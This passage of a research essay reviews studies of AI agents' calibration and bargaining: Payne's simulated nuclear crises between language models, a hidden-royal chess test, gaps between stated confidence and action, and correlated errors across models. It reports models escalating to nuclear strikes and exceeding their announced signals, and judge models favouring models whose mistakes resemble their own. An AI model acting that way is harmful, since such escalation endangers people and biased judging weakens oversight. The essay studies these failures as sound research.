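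| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

Payne calls the models generally accurate, but this is hard to judge because the steps on the scale are uneven. A model that predicted military exercises (40) when its opponent struck deep inside its territory (90) was within 50 points. A model that predicted a limited nuclear strike (450) missed by 125 points when its opponent chose the next option up, a nuclear attack on a homeland base (575). A fairer test would compare the models with a simple rule, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last move.

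Payne also reports an "optimism bias" of 135 to 179 points for the three models, but this is the average error of only the forecasts that were too low, so even an unbiased forecaster would score above zero. The overall bias in the table is better evidence. By that measure, only GPT-5.2 was too optimistic about its opponents' restraint, while Gemini expected more aggression than it met and Claude was close to neutral.

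Expecting restraint from an opponent is also different from expecting to win, and in these games it may have made models less aggressive. The state that escalated more in a turn gained territory, so a model that expected a mild move from its opponent could expect to keep up with a mild move of its own. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 underestimated how far its opponents would escalate, held back, and lost all four that it played against other models. When it played a copy of itself in one of these scenarios, the game ran for the full 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Payne suggests that Gemini's overestimates of its opponents' escalation may explain its aggressive responses.

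### How the models rated themselves and their opponents

Payne gives examples of the models rating their own forecasting, but does not statistically compare those ratings with the models' results. The examples show that a model could identify a weakness without correcting it. Claude wrote that its intellectual approach "may create overconfidence in managing nuclear dynamics", and threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn. GPT-5.2 wrote that its awareness of uncertainty had not improved its predictions, and continued to predict badly. These examples come from about 780,000 words of reasoning, so they can't show how often either model judged itself correctly.

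The models also misread the reasons for their opponents' behaviour. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but at middle levels they went further than announced 70% of the time. GPT-5.2 attributed the mismatch to Claude's "poor self-calibration". Payne thinks Claude deliberately exceeded its signals and that GPT-5.2, which prioritised consistency, could not interpret an opponent's behaviour that way.

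Opponents rated GPT-5.2's resolve as highly credible 51% of the time, more often than Claude's or Gemini's. That credibility did not protect it in games without a deadline, because it credibly signalled restraint. An opponent that predicted its behaviour well could therefore take more from it.

### Misjudged resolve before the last-minute strikes

The worst misjudgments came near deadlines. In the eleventh turn of a twelve-turn standoff, Claude led GPT-5.2 by 3.98 points of territory, and a lead of 5 would have ended the game. Claude described itself as "close to total victory" and thought GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. It expected GPT-5.2 to demonstrate a nuclear weapon, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's major cities and won.

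Gemini made a similar mistake in a game about the survival of its government. On the previous turn, GPT-5.2 had announced a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional offensive, so Gemini expected all-out conventional war. GPT-5.2 instead chose multiple tactical nuclear strikes, and one of the simulation's random accidents escalated them to strategic nuclear war.

Gemini's forecast was reasonable given GPT-5.2's record of doing less than it announced, but most of that record came from when GPT-5.2 still had many turns left. A deadline changes a losing side's incentives. If defeat leaves it with nothing and striking means losing the equivalent of 15% of the prize, it should strike whenever the chance of success is above 15%. In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". This resembles Japan's reasoning in 1941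 more than confidence in victory. The leading side had misjudged its opponent's resolve, and the losing side escalated without being optimistic.

A model could reason well and still misjudge its opponent's resolve because it lacked private information. At nuclear levels, an accident could raise a model's chosen action by one to three steps, and only that model was told that the increase was unintended. An opponent that treated the accident as a deliberate choice would overrate that model's resolve. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games.

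Misjudged strength played a smaller part because the models saw figures for both sides' forces every turn. The tournament had only 21 games, and only some scenarios had deadlines, so it can't show how much each kind of misjudgment contributed to escalation.

Payne's data don't include the models' estimates of their chances of winning, which the theory of mutual optimism needs. Claude's "close to total victory" might have meant 60% or 95%. Suppose GPT-5.2 gave itself a 40% chance, and fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 15% of the stakes. At 60%, Claude would demand at least 45% of the stakes and GPT-5.2 at least 25%, so they could settle. At 95%, Claude would demand at least 80%, and no division would satisfy both because their minimum demands would total 105%.

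The models also had no way to agree on a division. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, but these were one-sided and could have meant giving up territory, and no model ever chose one. In the minerals scenario, the instructions ruled out any partial victory. The lack of concessions is therefore weak evidence that the models overrated their chances.

### Chess with a hidden royal piece

In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) asked a model for probabilities as it played a version of chess in which each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. A player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. The first transfer is possible on a player's fourth turn, and each later one after 15 more moves. Every turn, the model chose a move and stated how likely particular enemy pieces were to be royal, and the game software recorded which piece actually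 was.

The main model was Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which played 80 games. When it captured a piece that it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal, the piece was royal in none of 22 cases in the first batch of games and one of 40 in the second. If its probabilities had been calibrated, at least 31 of these 62 captures should have won the game.

Part of the explanation is that players usually protect their most important piece. Suppose the model gives a piece a 60% chance of being royal, and the opponent leaves ordinary pieces open to capture 40% of the time but its royal piece only 5% of the time. If the piece is open to capture, the model should lower its estimate to about 16%. The chance to capture the piece is evidence that it isn't royal, much as winning an auction is evidence that the bidder overestimated the item's value. A general who finds an apparent headquarters lightly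 guarded has a similar reason to doubt that it is the real one.

Selection is unlikely to explain the whole result. If the 60% estimate were correct, the opponent would have to expose ordinary pieces about ninety times as often as its royal one to produce only one success in 62. Joshi also scored the model's guesses on every turn, including those when it captured nothing. Once the rules allowed the royal piece to change, these guesses were less accurate than assigning every enemy piece an equal probability.

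The opponent was always the same simple program, which followed fixed rules and ignored the model's beliefs. None of the prediction methods Joshi tried against it, including a purpose-built tracker with access to the game's internal state, was reliably better at locating the royal piece than giving every possible location equal probability. The model could therefore have been well calibrated by reporting equal probabilities. An opponent that responded to the position might reveal more about the piece's location, or might learn to set traps.

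Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is also a poor guide to other models, because it had the worst calibration of fifteen models in a separate comparison that Joshi cites. He replies that a generally overconfident model would score badly everywhere, whereas almost 99% or more of this model's excess error at captures came from its high-confidence claims. But the Brier score would tend to produce this pattern anyway. A wrong claim made with 80% confidence adds 0.64 to the total squared error, while one made with 10% confidence adds only 0.01, so a few confident mistakes can add more error than many cautious ones.

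Other models did better, though Joshi recorded far fewer of their captures.

| Model | Captures at high confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62 | 1 (2%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 14 | 2 (14%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24 | 7 (29%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, longer answers allowed | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 4 (50%) |

The samples are too small to rank the last four reliably. Gemini 3.1 Pro had four successes in eight, a result that a calibrated model with estimates only slightly above 50% could also produce. Gemini 3 Flash's result changed when Joshi let it write longer answers, so differences between models may partly reflect how long they could deliberate.

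It is also unclear whether the model captured pieces because it thought they were royal. In 74% of the 91 captures where it had named at least two suspects, it took a piece it had not named. In one game it gave one piece a 70% chance of being royal and another a 20% chance, then captured a third for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece was royal, and the model won. Capturing a valuable piece can be a good move even if it is very unlikely to be royal, so these captures differ from a war that makes sense only if the attacker expects to win.

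### When stated confidence and action come apart

The theory of mutual optimism assumes that a side's beliefs about winning determine which settlements it accepts. If an agent claims a 70% chance of winning but accepts an even split, its optimism does no harm. If it claims a 50% chance but refuses 60% of the prize, an auditor relying on its stated estimate would wrongly predict peace.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, compared the confidence that language models stated in static tests with their behaviour in interactive ones. According to Joshi, the models often acted against their stated confidence when betting on prediction markets, deciding whether to use a tool, or answering a user who challenged them. For instance, a model that gives an event a 60% chance should be willing to pay 50 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens.

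The gap also appears when errors are heavily penalized. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) finds that models' stated confidence is informative, but that they keep answering when the penalty makes it better to abstain. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. An agent that behaved this way in a dispute might estimate its chances well and still fight when the possible losses were too high.

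One possible reason is that a model's stated confidence reflects its commitment to an answer more than the chance that the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer a question, state their confidence, and then decide whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Their confidence was more closely related to this decision than to whether the answer was correct. If the same is true in disputes, an agent's "70%" may partly reflect its readiness to fight. Two agents that both say 70% might then be likely to fight, and better evidence about the odds might not change their decisions.

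A language model may also have more accurate information about an opponent in its internal activity than in its answers. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three openly available models in repeated two-player games, a form of poker, and a game about finding an impostor. They trained simple statistical models to predict facts such as an opponent's strategy or hidden card from a language model's internal activity. In four of five comparisons, these predictions were more accurate than the language model's own answers. Acting optimally on the predictions would have raised the language model's payoff in about 95% of games.

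However, Sobotka and colleagues found that putting the readings in the language models' instructions did not consistently improve their play. This suggests that sharing information has limits as a remedy, because an agent that learns its opponent's true strength can avoid a war only if it then changes its demands.

Beliefs about an opponent seem to affect some models' decisions. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) had a small DeepSeek reasoning model play 250 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. As the model reasoned, its belief about the opponent's strategy usually settled before its decision to cooperate or defect. Some opponents played tit for tat, copying the model's previous move. After several rounds of mutual defection, the model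 increasingly mistook such an opponent for one that always defects, and kept defecting when cooperation would have led to a better result.

In 95% of the rounds where the model misidentified a tit-for-tat opponent, it had reached the correct answer earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it. But some mistakes were unavoidable, because the model saw only the last ten rounds, and the two kinds of opponent looked identical if both players had defected in all ten. The model kept up a damaging conflict because it thought its opponent incapable of peace, so Das and Dube's result is closer to a spiral of mistrust than to mutual optimism.

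The strongest evidence against a general gap comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas and asked 16 questions about each. In one area, the models read transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to find a hidden enemy among them. Some questions asked for the probability that a certain player was the werewolf, and others asked for decisions, such as whether to vote that player out. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single degree of belief from some answers and used it to predict the others.

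For the most capable models, these predictions ordered two cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Stated probabilities also measured the inferred belief fairly well. Less capable models were much less consistent, which may explain why studies of smaller or older models find a larger gap. But the models were answering questions about finished games, and their choices had no consequences for them. We don't know whether they would be as consistent after 18 turns of a crisis.

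Consistency is also different from accuracy. A model that suspected every quiet player of being the werewolf could vote exactly as its beliefs implied and usually be wrong. If more capable agents act more reliably on their estimates, inflated estimates become more dangerous in their hands. Recalibrating their estimates would also work better, for the same reason. (Barkan and colleagues likewise found that models' decisions to accept coding tasks nearly always matched their stated estimates.)

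### The missing combination

None of these experiments combines all the conditions in the bargaining model.

| Experiment | Hidden strength | Losses from fighting | Division both sides can accept | Recorded chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payne's nuclear crises | little, since the models saw both sides' forces | yes | no | no |
| Joshi's hidden-royal chess | yes | no separate cost | no | no, only the royal piece's location |
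| Sobotka and colleagues' poker | yes | lost bets | no, only folding | no, only estimates of opponents' cards |
| Das and Dube's prisoner's dilemma | no, only a hidden strategy | lower payoffs | mutual cooperation, but no bargaining | no |
| Prasad and Nguyen's debates | only speeches not yet read | no | no | yes |

With only a few changes, Payne's simulation could test mutual optimism in AI agents almost directly. Researchers could hide part of each side's forces from the other, let either side propose a division of the territory, and ask both to estimate their chance of winning before each offer. They would also have to count losses from fighting in the final score, because in the existing games a state could win with a ruined army.

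## Errors shared by agents built on the same models

Rival companies or governments may run their agents on the same language model, or on different models trained on much of the same text, so their agents may make the same mistakes. These shared mistakes can make a fight more or less likely, depending on what the agents are wrong about.

### How often models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. Two good models often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 42% of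 the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Helm, the figures were 60% and 33%.

Other things equal, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 2 points more often on Helm. A shared base architecture added about 8 points on the first leaderboard. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 14 points more often than two average models. A company that switches from one strong model to another provider's strong model may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

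*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend with a measure that uses the probability each model gives to each answer. The measure compares how often two models would agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy. Suppose each question has four options and each model gives the right one a probability of 0.60. By chance, they would agree on the right answer with probability 0.36 and on a wrong one with probability 0.40 × 0.40 / 3, or about 0.05, for a total of 0.41. If they actually agree with probability 0.60, their agreement is 0.19 above chance out of a possible 0.59, so the score is about 0.32.

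Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. The overlap in errors rose with capability, and rose more steeply among models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar instruction data. Harder questions increased the overlap only slightly, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

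Both measures treat all the wrong answers to a question as equally likely. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Australia is more likely to say Sydney than Perth, so two models could often give the same wrong answer without having anything unusual in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by comparing how often a pair's wrong answers match with how often other models' wrong answers to the same question match. Results on multiple-choice tests can also reflect a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, this preference was the largest pattern apart from overall skill, and it depended on one small model.

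Numerical estimates avoid the problem with answer letters and are closer to what an agent needs when it judges the size of an army. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares 15 small models' rough estimates of quantities. The errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between different models. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. Mistakes in the answer key would make errors look shared, so some of the correlation may come from the key rather than the models.

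In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested small models on questions that invite common misconceptions. Errors correlated at 0.68 between copies of a model and at 0.40 between models from four different families. They also had ten copies of one model, whose errors correlated at 0.70, bet against each other in a simulated market. By the usual formula, ten such agents are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4 independent forecasters. A government that asked ten copies about its chances in a war and got the same answer from each would have little more evidence than if it had asked one.

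The highest correlation between different developers' models is also the hardest to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the prediction site Metaculus, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. But Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and the models' errors correlate partly because the outcomes were the same for all three. If two forecasters guessed independently and at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half the answers were yes, their errors would still correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. The direction of the errors is better evidence that the models share a bias. All three gave "yes" too high a probability on average, by 7 points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini.

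Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and subtracted the part of each trade explained by the gap between price and true value. The remainders were more alike among more capable models, whether or not the models came from the same provider. Not all of these remainders are errors, because a trader can have good reasons to respond to other things, such as volatility. The sample is also small, since seven models make only 21 pairs. Overlap between models from different developers has appeared in several kinds of task, so it is probably real, but researchers disagree about how much a shared developer adds.

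### Errors about the world and errors in one's own favour

Suppose sides A and B are equally likely to win a war, but both sides' agents overrate A's army and put A's chance of winning at 0.70. A's agent then gives its own side a 0.70 chance, and B's agent gives its own side 0.30. The errors cancel, so the estimates add up to 1.00 and a deal is possible. If each agent instead overrates its own side's chance by 0.20, both forecast 0.70. Their estimates add up to 1.40, and if war costs each side 0.15, no deal is possible because the excess of 0.40 is greater than the combined costs of 0.30.

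Suppose both agents overrate side A's chance of winning by w, and each also overrates its own side's chance by f. A's agent then overrates its side's chance by f + w and B's agent by f − w, so the two errors add up to 2f and w cancels out. If the agents run on different models and overrate side A by different amounts, the difference between those amounts remains in the sum. Agreement is therefore easier when the agents share a mistake about the world, but harder when they share a habit of favouring their own side.

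As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each agent's error about its own chance of winning follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.10. If the agents share errors about the world, their errors about their own chances are negatively correlated, because whatever raises one estimate lowers the other. If both favour their own side more in some disputes than in others, such as unfamiliar ones, the correlation is positive. The two estimates add up to 1.10 on average at any correlation, but their sum varies more widely when the correlation is higher.

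| Correlation between the agents' errors about their own chances | Standard deviation of the excess | No deal possible, costs of 0.15 each | No deal possible, costs of 0.02 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.06 | under 0.1% | 83% |
| 0 | 0.14 | 8% | 66% |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 15% | 62% |

The pattern reverses when the costs of fighting are low. With costs of 0.02 each, the average excess of 0.10 is larger than the total cost of 0.04, so a deal exists only when the errors happen to push the estimates well below their average. Shared errors about the world make this less likely. They reduce the risk of war only if the agents' average bias in their own favour is smaller than the cost of fighting.

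The wording of a question can also change a shared error from one kind to the other. The lean towards "yes" that Spiro found resembles the bias of Friedman's security officials, who too readily believed statements put to them. Suppose GPT-4o advises both sides and leans towards "yes" by 0.12, as it did on the Metaculus questions. If each copy is asked for the chance that its own side will win, the lean raises both estimates, and in an even contest they add up to 1.24. If both are asked for the chance that side A will win, they both overrate A, but the chances they give their own sides still add up to 1. Nobody has shown that the lean carries over to disputes, but a developer could guard against the resulting mutual optimism by asking both agents about the same named side.

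### An experiment to separate the two

Benchmark questions have no sides for a model to favour, so the overlap in errors that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues measured is evidence about w but not about f. The closest evidence on f comes from Prasad and Nguyen's debates, in which copies of the same model both expected to win, although each debater had written speeches for its own side before betting.

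Researchers could tell the cases apart by asking the same model for each side's chance of winning from three positions: as A's agent, as B's agent and as an outsider. Every copy would read the same file about both sides, so private information could not explain any disagreement. Each question would need a separate conversation, because a model asked for both chances together would probably make them add up to 100%. The next table, again with invented numbers, shows the answers to expect in an even contest if only one kind of error is present.

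| Error | A's and B's chances, asked as A's agent | Asked as B's agent | Asked as an outsider | Sum of the agents' estimates for their own sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrating side A | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Favouring one's own side | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.40 |
| Leaning towards "yes" | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70, 0.70 | 1.40 |

In all three rows, A's agent gives its own side a 0.70 chance, so a developer could not tell from that estimate alone which error the agent had made. Real models probably make all three errors at once. With several hundred disputes, researchers could estimate the size of each error and measure how the two agents' errors vary together. They would also need to replay the contests in software to find the true odds.

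Nobody seems to have published this test, but some studies contain parts of it. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) had a model play different people dividing resources. Some answers favoured the model's own role and others sacrificed that role's interests to benefit someone else, so self-favouring may depend on the model and the task. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that models resisted persuasion more as observers than when they played the person whose opinion was being challenged. If a model's role also affects its estimates of the chance of winning, researchers can't assume an outsider's estimate is unbiased without checking it against results.

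*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much models favour the user in 60 disputes, including one between roommates over whether to wash the dishes at once or let them soak overnight. The same position appears once as the user's own and once as the other person's, so a model that judged only the content would support it equally both times. Researchers could adapt this design by telling the model that it represents one of the roommates.

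### Whether a shared model supplies a common prior

The agreement theorems assume a common prior. This is a strong assumption about two people, but it looks more reasonable for two copies of a model, which assign the same probabilities to the same text apart from small computing differences. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that language models' choices were much more alike than people's, even with no reward for agreeing or disagreeing.

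Copies can still give different answers because developers usually add some randomness to a model's choice of words. When Begin and colleagues raised the setting that controls this randomness from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation between copies' errors fell from 0.85 to 0.54. An agent could remove most of this difference by averaging many answers to the same question.

Different prompts are a bigger problem, because agents on opposite sides of a dispute will always have them. Telling an agent that it represents side A gives it no evidence about side A's army. If its estimate of A's chance of winning rises anyway, it is acting as if it had a different prior from a copy that represents side B. The theorems require the agents to have the same prior beliefs, and sharing a model's parameters doesn't guarantee that.

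Instructions can greatly change what a model claims to believe. In *To Manipulate or Not* (2026), models debated human versus natural causes and rated their support for human causation from 0 to 6 before each debate. Models assigned the human side averaged 5.94, and those assigned the natural side averaged 2.59. Without an assigned position, GPT-6 Luna averaged 5.91 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite averaged 4.72, so the assignment made a larger difference than the choice between these two models. Some of this difference may be acting, but an agent that feigns confidence when it rejects an offer can cause the same fight as one that believes its claims.

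Begin and colleagues found that giving ten copies of a model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered their error correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Telling some copies to bet against the truth had a larger effect, and the errors of those copies correlated at −0.33 with those of honest copies.

The effect of separate fine-tuning, in which each developer trains a shared base model further, is less clear. Begin and colleagues found that preference optimization, which trains a model to give preferred answers a higher probability, raised the error correlation between agents from 0.56 to 0.80 in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a 70-billion-parameter one. But those agents all ran on the same tuned model, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when two companies tune the same base model on different data. Kim and colleagues' leaderboard included many models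 that individuals had adapted from a common base, and the extra 8 points of agreement suggest that sharing a base has a modest effect that persists after tuning.

Training on company data could also bias agents built on the same model, each toward its own company. Suppose two companies each train an agent on their own past patent disputes, and each kept better records of the cases it won. Both agents would learn to overrate the company they work for. The companies could correct this error by pooling their records, but rivals would have commercial reasons to keep those records secret.

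Sharing a model gives an agent one unusual way to check itself. Before it refuses an offer, it can ask a fresh copy of itself to estimate the other side's chance from the other side's position. Suppose it gives A a 0.70 chance as A's agent and gives B a 0.70 chance as B's agent. Its two estimates of A's chance are then 0.70 and 0.30, and averaging them to 0.50 removes the bias towards its own side if that bias is equally strong in both roles. The agent can do this without its opponent's cooperation. It can also do it when the opponent runs on a different model, but the result is then only a guess at how that model would judge the dispute. The copy also lacks any private information the real opponent has.

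This would help only if the agent acted on the result. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation*, models that could consult a copy of themselves that hadn't seen the biasing information mostly deferred to the copy's decision. That is encouraging, but the models were judging other people's disputes and had no side in them.

### When both agents agree on a mistake

Averaging the two roles would leave any error about the world in place. Suppose both agents put side A's chance at 0.80 when the true odds are even. They can agree on any division that gives A between 0.65 and 0.95 of the prize, which leaves B between 0.05 and 0.35. Fighting would truly be worth 0.35 to B, so the best of these deals is only as good for B as fighting, and most of the others are much worse. The agents avoid a war, but B's owner loses out because of their mistake.

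The same mistake can cause a failed attack if the weaker side cannot concede enough. Suppose B's owner lets its agent concede at most 0.60 of the prize. A's agent values fighting at 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65, so it attacks, although the attack is actually worth only 0.35. B's agent also expects A to win, so it has no reason to warn A that the attack will probably fail. The two agents agree about the odds, so this is not mutual optimism, but the war would not have happened if either had convinced the other of the truth.

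Discussion is unlikely to expose a mistake that both agents share. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a model adopts more wrong answers from a source whose errors resemble its own than from an equally unreliable source that errs at random. Confidence scores are not a reliable way to detect shared mistakes either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small comparison of four models on 46 difficult science questions, in which all four got six of the questions wrong. GPT-4.1 and Claude both had high average confidence scores on wrong answers they shared, at about 0.85 and 0.78.

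A third model acting as a neutral judge of the odds may share the error too. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated less accurate models, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones. Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy and still found that judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. If two companies used different models, a judge that resembled one company's model might unintentionally favour that company's case.

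Ross and colleagues' simulated market shows that agreement among agents can help or harm, depending on whether the information they share is correct. When the agents received an accurate signal of an asset's value, replacing random traders with language models brought the price closer to that value. In another condition, every agent also read comments claiming that the signal was 25% to 30% too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as when only random traders did. The comments told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the result partly measures obedience. Agents on both sides of a dispute could likewise be misled by the same false report about one side's strength, and their matching estimates would make the report seem better confirmed than it was.
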